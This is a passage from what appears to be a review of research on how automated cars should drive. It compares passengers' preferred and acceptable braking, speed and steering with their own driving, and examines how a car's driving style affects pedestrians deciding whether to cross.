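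These people could feel that a style resembled their own driving without wanting to ride that way. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.86 correlation in Basu and colleagues' experiment, though the separate days may explain the difference. But the group had only 11 people, and each style came from a single recording, so one driver's peculiarities could have affected every rating.

*Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024) compares the same rides with each participant's own driving. It suggests that a car could be more comfortable if it matched its user on several measures, including speed, but that matching human patterns of sideways jerk might make the ride worse. A passenger may therefore want the car to travel at the speed she would choose but steer more steadily than she does. This would also help explain why Haselberger and colleagues' participants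 didn't like their replays, which reproduced their steering but not their choice of speed.

### Trust and the wish for a slower car

Surveys reach more people than simulator studies do, but they can only compare how people want to be driven with how they say they drive. Delmas and colleagues gave 103 respondents short descriptions of a person in a Level 3 car. The descriptions varied the road (highway, secondary road or town street), the weather (clear or heavy rain) and the traffic (light or heavy). Respondents said how fast they would want the car to go if they were in that person's place, and how fast they would drive themselves. The researchers told them to assume that nobody would be fined for speeding.

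On average, people wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. In clear weather, for instance, they wanted 80 km/h instead of 83 on a secondary road, and 46 instead of 49 in town. The gap was small but statistically significant in all twelve combinations of road, weather and traffic.

It also depended on how much people trusted automated cars, which they rated from 1 to 5:

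wanted speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust

Someone with the lowest trust would want the car to go 7.8 km/h slower than she drives. At a trust score of 3 the gap is 3.8 km/h, and at 5 it disappears. Trust explained only 15% of the variation, so people with the same level of trust still wanted quite different speeds relative to their own.

Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian found much the same in a survey of 352 people, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021). They asked respondents how they handled speed, following distance, lane changes and overtaking, and then how they wanted a self-driving car to handle them. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they did, but those who trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted it to drive about as they did. Men described their own driving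 as more aggressive than women described theirs, and wanted a slightly more aggressive car.

Both surveys compare the driving style people prefer with how they think they drive, so they can't show whether people want to be driven the way they really drive. Asking both questions together may also have made the answers more alike. Neither survey followed anyone over time, and people who trust automated cars may differ from others in many ways, so the results don't show that a nervous passenger will want the car to drive faster once she gets used to it.

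In Hartwich's dissertation, described below, participants' acceptance of automated driving rose after their first simulated ride and stayed about the same after another one roughly six weeks later. If their preferred speed changes in the same way, a car could learn it fairly early, but she didn't test that.

### People who liked their own driving

The best evidence for copying the owner's driving style comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) reported that most drivers preferred their own style or a similar one. *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner and Griesche, 2017) gives more detail on what appear to be the same experiments.

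Forty-one people drove in a moving simulator and overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane motorway. They did this 25 times in each of three situations: with the left lane free, with a car coming up in it at 140 km/h, and with one coming up at 160 km/h. Software then sorted the manoeuvres into four typical styles for each situation. Thirty-five of the drivers returned some months later and rode in a Level 2 car. They watched the car overtake in three different ways, then said which was best and which was worst. Each way of overtaking received a score:

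score = (times best − times worst) ÷ times rated

A style that somebody rated best twice and worst once in six comparisons therefore scored 1/6.

Participants rated their own style positively in all three situations, though to varying degrees. In each situation, they rated one style with small gaps and hard sideways acceleration significantly worse than the others. People who drove that way themselves preferred larger gaps and gentler movements from the car. So even in this study, copying the owner's driving would have suited moderate drivers better than rough ones.

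The researchers then tried predicting each person's favourite style from how that person drove, and compared the result with giving everyone the style that was most popular on average.

| Situation | Most popular style | Predicted style |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane free | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Car approaching at 140 km/h | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Car approaching at 160 km/h | 0.23 | 0.48 |

People's driving therefore contained useful information about how they wanted to be driven, even when the two differed. When the left lane was empty, the popular style was almost as good as the predicted one, and Käthner and Griesche also found that a large majority liked certain styles. The predictions' advantage may be smaller than it appears, because the presentation reports no test on new drivers, and a rule fitted to 35 people usually works better on them than on anyone else.

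In her dissertation, *Supporting Older Drivers Through Emerging In-Vehicle Technologies* (2017), Hartwich found that whether people want to be driven the way they drive depends on age. This part also appeared as a journal article in 2018. She compared 20 drivers aged 25 to 35 with 20 aged 65 to 84 in a simulator without motion. In the first session, they drove 7.5 km of rural road and highway and then rode in a replay of their drive. In the second, they rode in the same replay again and in two recordings of other participants' drives. During each ride they pressed a button harder the more uncomfortable they felt, and afterwards they filled in questionnaires.

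The younger drivers found their own driving style more comfortable and enjoyable than other people's, while the older drivers found their own less comfortable and enjoyable. Ratings of discomfort and acceptance followed the same pattern. Older drivers also enjoyed a ride more the more its speed exceeded their own, as long as it kept to the speed limit. Hartwich suggests that they drive slowly to make up for weaker senses and slower reactions, and see no reason for the car to do the same.

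This is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. Hartwich took the other people's drives from a pool of 16, after removing any with slight speeding, unnecessarily slow driving or a missed exit. She replaced participants' own drives only if they had missed the exit. An older person who had driven unnecessarily slowly on the highway was therefore comparing a poor drive with better ones, and might have preferred those at any age.

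Findings on age vary between studies. An entry on Encyclopedia.pub describes one study in which younger drivers preferred a defensive style to their own, and another in which older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one. The second result needn't contradict Hartwich, since older drivers can want a car to drive a little faster than they do without wanting it to drive aggressively.

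### Why passengers might want something different

One common explanation is that people take more risks when they feel in control. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers videos of traffic and told half to imagine they were driving and half to imagine they were passengers. Those who imagined driving chose significantly faster speeds. The two groups did not differ significantly in following distance, the gaps in traffic they would accept, or overtaking. Feeling in control may therefore explain why passengers want a slower car, but it does less to explain why they would want a longer gap.

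People also differ in how much they want control. In Hammond and Horswill's *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, drivers with a strong desire for control intended to drive faster and were willing to pull out into smaller gaps. These drivers might be the worst off in a car that copies them, because they would be travelling fast without being in control, but neither experiment tested this.

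Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, offer some support from real roads. They had 13 people drive a 180 km route and compared the drivers' risk ratings with those of people who weren't driving. The drivers gave the lowest ratings, and observers who watched on video gave the highest. Starkey and Charlton also question how accurately video tasks measure drivers' sense of risk, which is a reason for caution about Horswill and McKenna's result.

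Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018), in *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, found the opposite on a test track. Twenty-five participants sat in the passenger seat of a van while a researcher drove through two bends at set speeds, and they pressed a pedal if they wanted to slow down. Later they used accelerator and brake pedals to signal the driver to go faster or slower until they reached their highest comfortable speed. The speeds they chose this way were lower than the set speeds they had tolerated earlier.

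If control made people bolder, the participants should have chosen higher speeds. But choosing a speed is different from tolerating one that someone else chose, and the participants never controlled the steering. The team also excluded three people who held the accelerator down for an entire run, who were presumably among those most willing to go fast. The experiment shows that the effect depends on what people control and what the researchers ask them, but it doesn't refute the control explanation.

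Another explanation is that the same movement feels different to passengers because they can't anticipate it as a driver can. They would then want gentler movements even if they felt no less safe than when driving, and experiments in a simulator without motion would tend not to detect this effect.

In *Fostering Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Styles*, people trusted the car less when they thought it was going faster than expected, or braking harder or more gently than expected. This suggests that surprise matters as well as force. A very gentle stop can worry someone who would have braked harder by then. Defensive drivers found an aggressive car's manoeuvres less appropriate than a defensive car's, while aggressive drivers showed no significant difference. A defensive style is therefore the safer default when the car has no information about its passenger.

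Poor self-knowledge can hide the difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven, though it doesn't make them want a gentler ride. An owner who asks for a car that drives like her may believe that she brakes earlier and leaves more room than she does. She might then dislike a car that learned from recordings of her driving, even though it would drive as she had asked.

### Evidence from ordinary traffic

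Most of these findings come from simulators. Haselberger and colleagues compared about twenty earlier studies, of which only two took place in ordinary motorway traffic, both in Germany. One of those two, with 42 participants, found that the car's movements felt more demanding in automated driving than in manual driving, which supports the explanation based on motion.

The other study put 60 people in a prototype automated car that changed lanes rarely or often. They felt more discomfort when it rarely changed lanes. A car that seldom changes lanes is defensive by the usual definition, but it may also spend a long time behind slow trucks. People's preferences also depended on circumstances such as time pressure. Passengers who want larger gaps and softer braking don't necessarily want a car that is cautious about everything.

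### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Design | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Fixed simulator, disguised replays | 15 students | Preferred a more defensive style than their own, and often mistook it for theirs |
| Haselberger and colleagues | Moving simulator, replayed steering | 32 adults | Preferred passive steering to their own |
| Peng and colleagues | Moving simulator, recordings of others | 24 adults | Sensation seekers found aggressive driving natural, but defensive driving more comfortable |
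| Delmas and colleagues | Written scenarios | 103 adults | Wanted about 3 km/h less than their stated speed, and no less if trust was high |
| Florida Atlantic University | Survey | 352 people | Most wanted a milder version of their stated style |
| Käthner and Griesche | Moving simulator, overtaking | 35 drivers | Most preferred a style like their own, but rough drivers wanted a gentler one |
| Hartwich | Fixed simulator, replays | 20 younger and 20 older drivers | Younger drivers preferred their own style, older drivers preferred others' |

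The results fit together best if people differ less in how they want to be driven than in how they drive. Rough drivers would then want a car that drives more gently than they do, slow older drivers would want a faster one, and moderate drivers would be happy with one that drives like them. This would also explain why Basu and colleagues' very cautious participants preferred a bolder style in the lane change.

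Suppose passengers want a headway halfway between the one they keep as drivers and a generally comfortable one of 1.8 seconds. A driver who keeps 1 second would want 1.4 as a passenger, and a driver who keeps 2 seconds would want 1.9. A car that copied their driving would be wrong by 0.4 and 0.1 seconds, and a car that gave both of them 1.8 seconds would be wrong by the same amounts. Researchers could find support for either approach in the same data, depending on whom they tested, but a car that combined the two would do better than both. The DLR team's predictions combined them in roughly this way.

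Part of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. Someone who happened to drive more roughly than usual on the day of the recording will seem to prefer a gentler style than her own, even if she wants to be driven exactly as she usually drives. This is a risk when researchers record each person only once, as Hartwich did. The risk is smaller in the DLR experiments, where people overtook 25 times in each situation.

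However, some participants in the MAVERIC study preferred a car that drove more aggressively than they did. An engineer could reasonably start with a fairly defensive style, but shouldn't assume it will suit everyone.

Nearly all these studies report which style people liked best, which leaves open how much it matters if the car gets the style slightly wrong. Haselberger and colleagues' participants preferred the passive style to their own steering, but still rated their own 7.1 out of 10 for comfort.

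## What occupants accept, compared with what they prefer

Someone who ranks one ride above another may be happy with both. Many of Haselberger and colleagues' participants, for example, would probably have accepted either the passive steering or their own. A car programmed with only the ranking will always aim for the favourite. If it also had data showing that the runner-up was acceptable, it could use that style when it suited a pedestrian or kept traffic moving.

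Comparisons alone can't show whether a passenger finds either option acceptable. Suppose two passengers each prefer a gentle stop to a hard one with a probability of 0.69, but one finds both stops acceptable and the other finds both unacceptable. The car learns the same weights for both passengers because their answers look the same.

To tell them apart, the car has to ask about one ride at a time, for example "Would you ride like this again?" The pairwise formula can handle this if it treats refusing the ride as another option, with a reward t:

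P(ride is acceptable) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(t − R(ride)))

If the gentle stop has a reward of 1.0 and the hard stop 0.2, the two passengers might look like this:

| Passenger | Accepts the gentle stop | Accepts the hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (t = −1) | 88% | 77% |
| Hard to please (t = 2) | 27% | 14% |

The car can brake hard with the first passenger when it has another reason to. The second passenger usually finds even the better of the two stops unacceptable, so the car needs to find a third way of stopping.

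Researchers can also set a threshold on a rating scale, count how often people take over from the car, or see whether they keep using it. These measures can give different results.

### Braking at crosswalks and intersections

Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, tested braking in a real automated car on a test track. Their 41 participants, all used to European driving, rode as passengers while the car braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². At a crosswalk, the researchers varied how long an approaching pedestrian was visible. At a blind intersection, another vehicle approached in only some runs.

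The three rates leave the car very different amounts of time to decide. From 30 km/h, for example, they work out as follows:

| Braking | Distance to stop | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s² | 23 metres | 5.6 seconds |
| 2.5 m/s² | 14 metres | 3.3 seconds |
| 3.5 m/s² | 10 metres | 2.4 seconds |

Passengers generally preferred the lower two rates, but they accepted 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian appeared more unexpectedly. They may have been judging the braking by whether the car could have stopped in time with less. If someone appears 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the car can't stop in time at 2.5 m/s², and a passenger who sees this has less reason to object to harder braking.

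At the blind intersection, the approaching vehicle affected comfort less than the braking rate did, and passengers again favoured the lower two rates. So passengers don't always excuse hard braking when there is something to brake for. This may be because a blind intersection is known in advance, so a car can slow down gently whether or not anyone is there.

The hardest braking in the experiment was about half the maximum a car can reach on a dry road, and close to the level that drivers avoid at yellow lights. The results therefore don't show the hardest braking occupants would accept in an emergency.

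Another test-track study, *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (2024), compared three ways of building up the braking, one in a single step and two in stages. The 36 participants had favourites but rated all three positively, so a profile they liked less would have made the ride somewhat less comfortable, though not bad.

### The ideal moment and the last acceptable one

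Stange, Helweg and Vollrath (2022), in *Take a Seat!*, measured preference and acceptance directly. Thirty people rode in a fixed simulator towards a junction where a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing. They pressed a button to make the car brake, sometimes at the moment they considered ideal and sometimes at the last moment they considered acceptable. The car then braked as hard as needed to stop at the line.

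| Speed | Ideal distance from the person crossing | Last acceptable distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 39.3 metres | 27.3 metres |
| 50 km/h | 63.1 metres | 41.4 metres |

At 30 km/h, passengers would therefore accept the car braking about 1.4 seconds later than they consider ideal. In the crosswalk example, the early stop begins 40 metres away, almost exactly their ideal distance. The late stop begins at 20 metres, so the average participant would have found it unacceptable, although it needs only 1.7 m/s² of braking, half of what passengers accepted in Carlowitz and colleagues' study.

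The two results are compatible if passengers care about when the car responds as well as how hard it brakes. In the simulator, they could see the person crossing from far away, so a car that kept its speed would have seemed not to be responding. A limit on braking force alone would not address this timing. The comparison is rough because the simulator didn't move, so passengers couldn't feel the braking. They also controlled when the braking began, which Stange and colleagues think may have made the situation feel less risky than it would in a real robotaxi.

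Participants also rated each approach on an eight-point scale that ran from "harmless" through "unpleasant" and "dangerous" to "not acceptable". At 50 km/h, the last acceptable moment scored 3.3 on average, slightly worse than "medium unpleasant". Participants therefore stopped finding the approach acceptable well before they felt in danger. A car designed to brake only when ratings reached "not acceptable" would brake much later than the moment the same people chose with the button.

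### Accepting an unfamiliar manoeuvre

In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018), drivers liked a system that changed lanes quite differently from the way they did. Twenty-nine people drove on a simulated three-lane motorway and overtook 12 slower vehicles in each of three drives. In one, they drove manually. In another, a Level 2 system drove until they needed to overtake, which they had to do themselves. In the third, a Level 3 system also did the overtaking once they moved the indicator lever.

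Sixty percent of participants preferred the Level 3 system and 37% the Level 2 system. Participants also found the Level 3 system more satisfying, though not significantly more useful. Madigan and colleagues conclude that people would rather not have to intervene, and that matching a driver's own style may matter less than other researchers had assumed. If so, they add, people might accept a car that drives more slowly or smoothly than they do, which could reduce emissions and improve traffic flow.

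This is reasonable evidence about acceptance but weak evidence about preferred driving style. No participant compared the system's lane change with an automated copy of their own, so they may have put up with an unfamiliar path because it saved them work. Taking over also made their driving worse. Their peak sideways acceleration averaged 0.88 m/s² after a takeover, compared with 0.73 m/s² when they had been driving all along. The overtaking lane was always empty, so the system never had to choose a gap that might have worried them.

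### What a takeover means

Takeovers are an obvious measure of acceptance, because a driver who presses a pedal has rejected what the car was doing at that moment. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) examined why drivers take over. Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed while the driver steered. After every intervention, drivers recorded a voice note explaining what they had done and why.

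The 17 drivers in the final data intervened 3,335 times in 4,334 km, or about once every 1.3 km. Nine of them still said they were satisfied with the system in general, six were neutral and two were dissatisfied. This suggests that drivers sometimes intervened even when they found the car acceptable.

According to their notes, the most common reason for intervening was personal taste, as when a driver pressed the accelerator because the car had slowed too much for a bend. Drivers also had to intervene in situations the system wasn't designed to handle, such as red lights, and when it had the wrong speed limit or other faulty data. A car that learned from every pedal press as if it were a complaint about driving style would misinterpret many of them.

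Frequent interventions were associated with lower satisfaction, and all 17 drivers said they would be happier if they needed fewer. One press of the accelerator therefore shows what a driver would have preferred, while repeated presses suggest that the driver may stop using the system. This study couldn't show when drivers would stop, because the researchers had asked them to use the system as much as possible.

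In *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference through Implicit Inputs*, Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) recorded takeovers and preferences separately. Thirty-six people supervised a simulated Level 2 car as it dealt with pedestrians and traffic at city intersections. The car had four driving styles, ranging from highly defensive to highly aggressive. The researchers told participants to press a pedal whenever they felt unsafe or uncomfortable, and the car took control again after two seconds without input.

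In some drives, participants used a screen after each event to say whether the car should drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same, and the car changed its style to match. In others, they used it to report whether their trust had risen or fallen, and the car became more aggressive as trust grew. A participant could ask for a more defensive car without touching the pedals, and so state a preference without rejecting the ride.

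In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), several of the same researchers also had people ride with adapting styles in a Level 2 simulator. They found that trust was important both to which style people preferred and to whether they took over. Pressing the brake was also among the main factors associated with people's preferences. The same takeover can therefore reflect dislike of the style or lack of trust in the car. More defensive driving might suit someone who dislikes the style, while someone who doubts that the car has seen a pedestrian might only need a sign that it has.

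Robotaxi passengers have no pedals to press when a ride becomes unacceptable, so a company would need another way to detect it. Facial expressions look unpromising. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), 32 people continuously rated their comfort in a simulator. They reported discomfort during braking and cornering, then relief or even positive comfort as the ride went on, but facial recognition software didn't detect when they felt unsafe. Because discomfort can fade during a ride, a single score at the end could also miss it. A passenger who was frightened for three seconds might still rate the whole ride highly.

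### Whether people get used to a style

In Hartwich's experiment, acceptance rose with the first ride. If acceptance grows with experience, a car shouldn't treat a newcomer's first refusal as final.

In *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, Hunter, Ulwelling and colleagues (2023) took 48 people on repeated simulated drives in an automated car and a small automated sidewalk vehicle. They concluded that trust can grow when people are unfamiliar with a vehicle. But they had chosen a defensive or aggressive driving style for each participant based on a screening survey, to give trust the best chance of growing. The experiment therefore can't show whether people learn to accept a style they dislike.

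Trust doesn't always rise, either. *TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) gave 31 people two simulated rides of about 12 minutes each, with events such as a pedestrian crossing and an unexpected overtaking truck. Participants' general tendency to trust automation averaged 3.24 out of 5 before the rides and 3.37 afterwards, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The questionnaire measured trust in the car itself only after the rides, so we can't tell whether their trust in it grew.

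Paying passengers could provide better evidence, because they decide each time whether to ride again. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that some are relaxed enough to fall asleep, although the companies don't publish figures. Someone who sleeps through a ride presumably finds it acceptable, but tired or drunk people fall asleep in other vehicles too.

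Regular riders are also a selected group, since people who hated their first ride have stopped booking. To find out whether acceptance grows, an operator would have to keep the driving style constant and follow everyone who took a first ride, including those who never took a second. The San Francisco rider who started taking Waymos downtown did so after the cars had become more assertive, so the rider's change of habit doesn't show that people get used to a style.

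### Braking that injures people

Hard braking can also cause injuries. In August 2026, TechCrunch used data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration to report on injuries to people who test robotaxis for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) relays the total of at least 24 injuries, including sprains and whiplash, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025.

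BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that eleven of the injuries came from Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, and occurred in 2025. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no reason anyone could explain. Zoox's drivers said their cars braked abruptly for debris that wasn't there, and Richman adds that some said this was still happening in July 2026.

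Waymo replied that safety is its main priority. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. The injury count doesn't show how likely a passenger is to be hurt, because people in test vehicles spend far longer on board than customers do. Riding was also the drivers' job, so the fact that they kept doing it doesn't mean they found the braking acceptable.

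An automated car should sometimes be allowed to brake hard enough to injure an occupant. Another Waymo test driver needed 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. If the car couldn't have avoided the children more gently, few people would object to its braking that hard. Braking equally hard for debris that isn't there harms the occupant and protects nobody. The remedy in that case is better detection, because giving comfort more weight can't help when the car wrongly detects an imminent collision.

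### An acceptable range in the reward function

These findings favour treating acceptance as a limit and preference as a score. After ruling out plans that are unsafe or illegal, the car would solve this problem:

choose the drive with the lowest penalty, among drives that the occupants accept in this situation

Zoey, the simulated passenger who felt sick, needed a limit of this kind, but the limit has to change with the situation. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres away. Going by the average answers in Stange and colleagues' simulator, the car can start braking anywhere between about 40 and 27 metres from the pedestrian. Within that range, the penalty can account for the pedestrian's doubt, the traffic behind or the energy the car uses, and the passenger will still find the result good enough.

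If the pedestrian first appears 12 metres away, the car must brake at 2.9 m/s² to stop before the crosswalk. A fixed limit of 2.5 m/s² would rule out every plan that does this, so the limit should rise to at least the 3.5 m/s² that passengers accepted on the test track. At 7 metres the car must brake at 5 m/s², which is harder than anything those passengers experienced. It should still brake that hard, because avoiding the collision matters more than the occupants' comfort.

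If the last acceptable distance averages 27 metres, that average is a poor limit, because roughly half of passengers want the car to start braking sooner. If passengers' limits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres, a robotaxi that knows nothing about its passenger would have to start braking by about 34 metres to satisfy nine in ten. That leaves 6 metres, or 0.7 seconds, in which the car can choose when to brake based on other aims. A car that had learned its passenger's limit would often have more room.

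## How the car's driving style affects pedestrians

The distance at which a car starts braking for a crosswalk affects whether a pedestrian at the kerb crosses in front of it or waits for it to pass. The pedestrian therefore has more reason to notice whether the car starts braking 40 metres away or 20 than a passenger who is reading, who may not notice the difference.

### How a pedestrian decides to cross

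Researchers describe a pedestrian's decision to cross mainly in terms of whether the time gap is long enough. The time gap is the car's distance from the crossing point divided by its speed, so a car 40 metres away at 30 km/h leaves a gap of 4.8 seconds. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) cites British crossing speeds of about 1.3 to 1.6 m/s for younger adults and 1.1 to 1.2 m/s for older ones. At those speeds, crossing a single 3.5-metre lane takes 2.2 to 3.2 seconds. In the research Hulse reviews, people rarely accepted gaps shorter than two seconds and more often accepted gaps of at least three.

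People don't judge time gaps very accurately, and some researchers think they rely more on distance. Hulse describes a virtual-reality experiment by Nuñez Velasco and colleagues in which the gap stayed at four seconds while the car's speed varied. More participants crossed when the car was travelling at 20 km/h than at 10 km/h. A four-second gap is 22 metres long at the higher speed and 11 metres at the lower, so the faster car was further away even though it would arrive just as soon. A pedestrian who relies on distance will therefore tend to take more risks with faster cars.

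Braking lengthens the gap and suggests that the car will stop. In the crosswalk example, the car that brakes late is 20 metres away after 2.4 seconds and still travelling at 30 km/h. The gap has shrunk to 2.4 seconds, which many pedestrians would refuse. The car that brakes early is 22.5 metres away by then and has slowed to 22.5 km/h. Even if it stopped braking at that point, it would need another 3.6 seconds to arrive.

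Many pedestrians wait for a vehicle to stop, not just slow down, before they cross. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) summarises observations at a zebra crossing without traffic lights, where 46% of pedestrians waited until the vehicle had stopped, 18% waited until it slowed down, and 2% crossed without waiting for any reaction. In the other 34% of cases, the vehicle didn't give way and the pedestrian crossed after it had passed.

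An early, gentle stop can delay a pedestrian who waits for the car to stop fully. The early stop in the example takes 9.6 seconds and the late one takes 7.2, so this pedestrian would wait 2.4 seconds longer for the car that brakes early. A car could serve both kinds of pedestrian by braking early and a little harder. At 1.7 m/s² from the start, it would stop after 4.8 seconds, but 20 metres short of the crosswalk, which might puzzle its passengers.

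Most of the pedestrians in that research said they tried to make eye contact with drivers, which is impossible if nobody is driving. Losing eye contact may matter less than it seems, because drivers seldom signal back and pedestrians already have to get most of their information from how cars move. Schwartz and Gronier cite another study in which about 4% of drivers made a hand gesture when they let someone cross, and fewer than 1% of vehicles flashed their headlights or sounded the horn.

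### Movement compared with external displays

Many companies have proposed replacing the driver's gestures with lights or screens on the outside of automated cars. *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles* (Madigan, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared such a display with the car's movement. Each of the 38 participants walked across a virtual street 52 times in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds.

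In every trial, the car approached a junction at 25 mph (40 km/h) and stopped at the line. In trials where it yielded, it then crept towards the pedestrian for four seconds and stopped again to let them cross. In the others, it accelerated past them. Participants crossed first in 77% of the trials in which the car yielded and 26% of those in which it didn't.

In half of the yielding trials, a band of light around the windscreen pulsed in cyan. People started to cross after an average of 7.2 seconds with the light on and 7.8 seconds without it. A zebra crossing made a much larger difference (6.1 seconds with one and 8.9 without), and the light had no significant effect at zebra crossings. Displays may therefore be most useful where it is unclear who should go first.

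In interviews afterwards, 18 of 31 participants said they had based their decision on the car's speed, and six said they had used the light. Ten were completely unsure what the light meant. Ten thought it meant they should go, which could be dangerous on a real street if another car were coming. Real displays might also work less well than this one, because the light appeared only on cars that yielded, so participants could learn to rely on it completely.

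Madigan and colleagues describe a 2018 virtual reality experiment in which Jayaraman and colleagues tested three driving styles. The defensive car stopped for the pedestrian, the normal one slowed down, and the aggressive one carried on at full speed. Whether a car gives way at all is a bigger difference than most people mean by driving style. People trusted the aggressive car more at crossings with traffic lights than at crossings without them, as one would expect if the lights were already protecting them. The car's style probably matters most where nothing else makes the car stop.

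In her doctoral research, *Automated Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Yang (2024) connected a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator so that pedestrians encountered cars driven by real people. The drivers' braking and sideways movement influenced pedestrians' decisions more than zebra markings did. Pedestrians also changed their crossing decisions as they gained experience, so experiments on first encounters may not predict how people will behave once they meet automated cars every day.

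Crossing behaviour doesn't fully show what pedestrians want, because someone can cross in front of a car and feel frightened the whole way. The factory workers who squeezed a trigger when a truck made them feel threatened provided information that their movements alone would not have.

### The effect of the label "self-driving"

Pedestrians might also feel uneasy just because they know nobody is driving. To separate this reaction from the effect of driving style, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) deceived their participants in *Autonomy bias*. In an online survey, 1,133 people in British Columbia watched eight short videos of cars and pedestrians at Vancouver crosswalks without traffic lights. People presumably drove all the cars, but the survey described four of them as self-driving and varied which four at random. About half the participants therefore rated each car as self-driving, and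 the rest rated the same car as a regular vehicle.

Only eight people voiced suspicions about the deception before the researchers revealed it. They excluded 42 people who had probably seen through it and analysed the answers of the other 1,091.

The videos differed in passing time, the time between one party leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it. Each extra second of passing time raised participants' ratings of the pedestrian's comfort by 1.1 points on a scale from −10 to +10. The self-driving label lowered them by 0.45 points on average, equivalent to losing 0.4 seconds of passing time. In earlier research by the same group, cars had to leave pedestrians 1.2 seconds more than bicycles did for people to find the two equally comfortable.

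The average conceals that the label affected people in opposite ways. For 41% of people, it had the same effect as losing at least a second, and for 34%, the same effect as gaining at least a second. Gill and colleagues calculate that self-driving cars would have to allow an extra 3.7 seconds for 85% of people to be as comfortable with them as with other cars.

That figure is probably too high. Each person rated only eight videos, so the individual estimates were very noisy, which makes people look more different from each other than they are. The estimates had a standard deviation of 3.8 points, but their average standard error was 3.2 points. If people's true biases follow a bell curve, removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of about two points, and the extra time needed falls to a little over two seconds. The average of 0.4 seconds is more reliable because it combines everyone's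 answers.

Participants also judged the comfort of someone else on a screen. They might react more strongly to the label, or forget about it, if they were stepping into the road themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that a small change in timing could offset the average person's unease about an automated car. Early automated cars don't seem to have made this change. Gill and colleagues cite an analysis of on-road tests in two American cities and Singapore, where passing times with automated cars were 0.02 to 0.13 seconds shorter than with human drivers.

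### Driverless shuttles in London

Hulse studied people who encountered real automated vehicles during a 2018 trial in Greenwich, London. Before the trial began, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of injury for different road users. On average, they thought automated vehicles would be about as dangerous to pedestrians as ordinary ones.

Two researchers then watched 330 people encounter the shuttles on a path shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttles were 3.7-metre electric pods with the word "driverless" on the side. They travelled at about 15 km/h, with a steward on board who could take over.

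Of the 66 people who crossed a pod's path, 48% crossed in front of it and only 11% waited for it to pass. In the studies of ordinary vehicles that Hulse cites, 35% to 40% of pedestrians waited at unmarked crossing points. About half of those who crossed in front of the pod did so when it was no more than 10 metres away. At 15 km/h, the pod would cover that distance in 2.4 seconds, slightly less than the 2.6 seconds an average adult needs to cross its lane.

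This initial boldness faded during the crossing. The remaining 41% set off while the pod was approaching but then went behind it, and nearly a third of them slowed down. Some of those who crossed in front sped up as it came closer. Hulse concluded that people were adapting sensibly to the pod and not taking undue risks. But these changes in boldness happened within a few seconds, during individual encounters. The researchers didn't follow anyone to see whether they became bolder or more careful over the five weeks of observation.

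The other 264 people met a pod travelling along the path. Of these, 95% moved aside when it came towards them and 73% when it approached from behind. Before the pods arrived, most people had walked in the middle of the path or spread out across it. Nobody was hurt, but Hulse warns that repeatedly having to make way could become a real inconvenience, and that some people might avoid the area altogether.

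The trial can't show how much of this was due to automation, because it had no human-driven pods for comparison and people may cross confidently in front of anything that moves at 15 km/h. It also recorded few crossings. But the study does show that a slow vehicle that injures no one can still change how people use a public space.

### Waymo's crosswalk behaviour

In San Francisco, faster automated cars drive on ordinary streets, but most of the published evidence about how they behave around pedestrians is anecdotal. In December 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described trying to cross his own street at a marked crosswalk. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that he would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it stopped. In one week he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't stop.

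Waymo told Fowler that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that the company was putting its prediction above a law meant to protect him. His method also shows how such a prediction can go wrong, because someone who steps out and then pauses looks much like someone who has decided to let the car go first. If the software classifies the pedestrian's caution as a decision to wait, the car keeps going, which gives the pedestrian good reason to be even more cautious next time.

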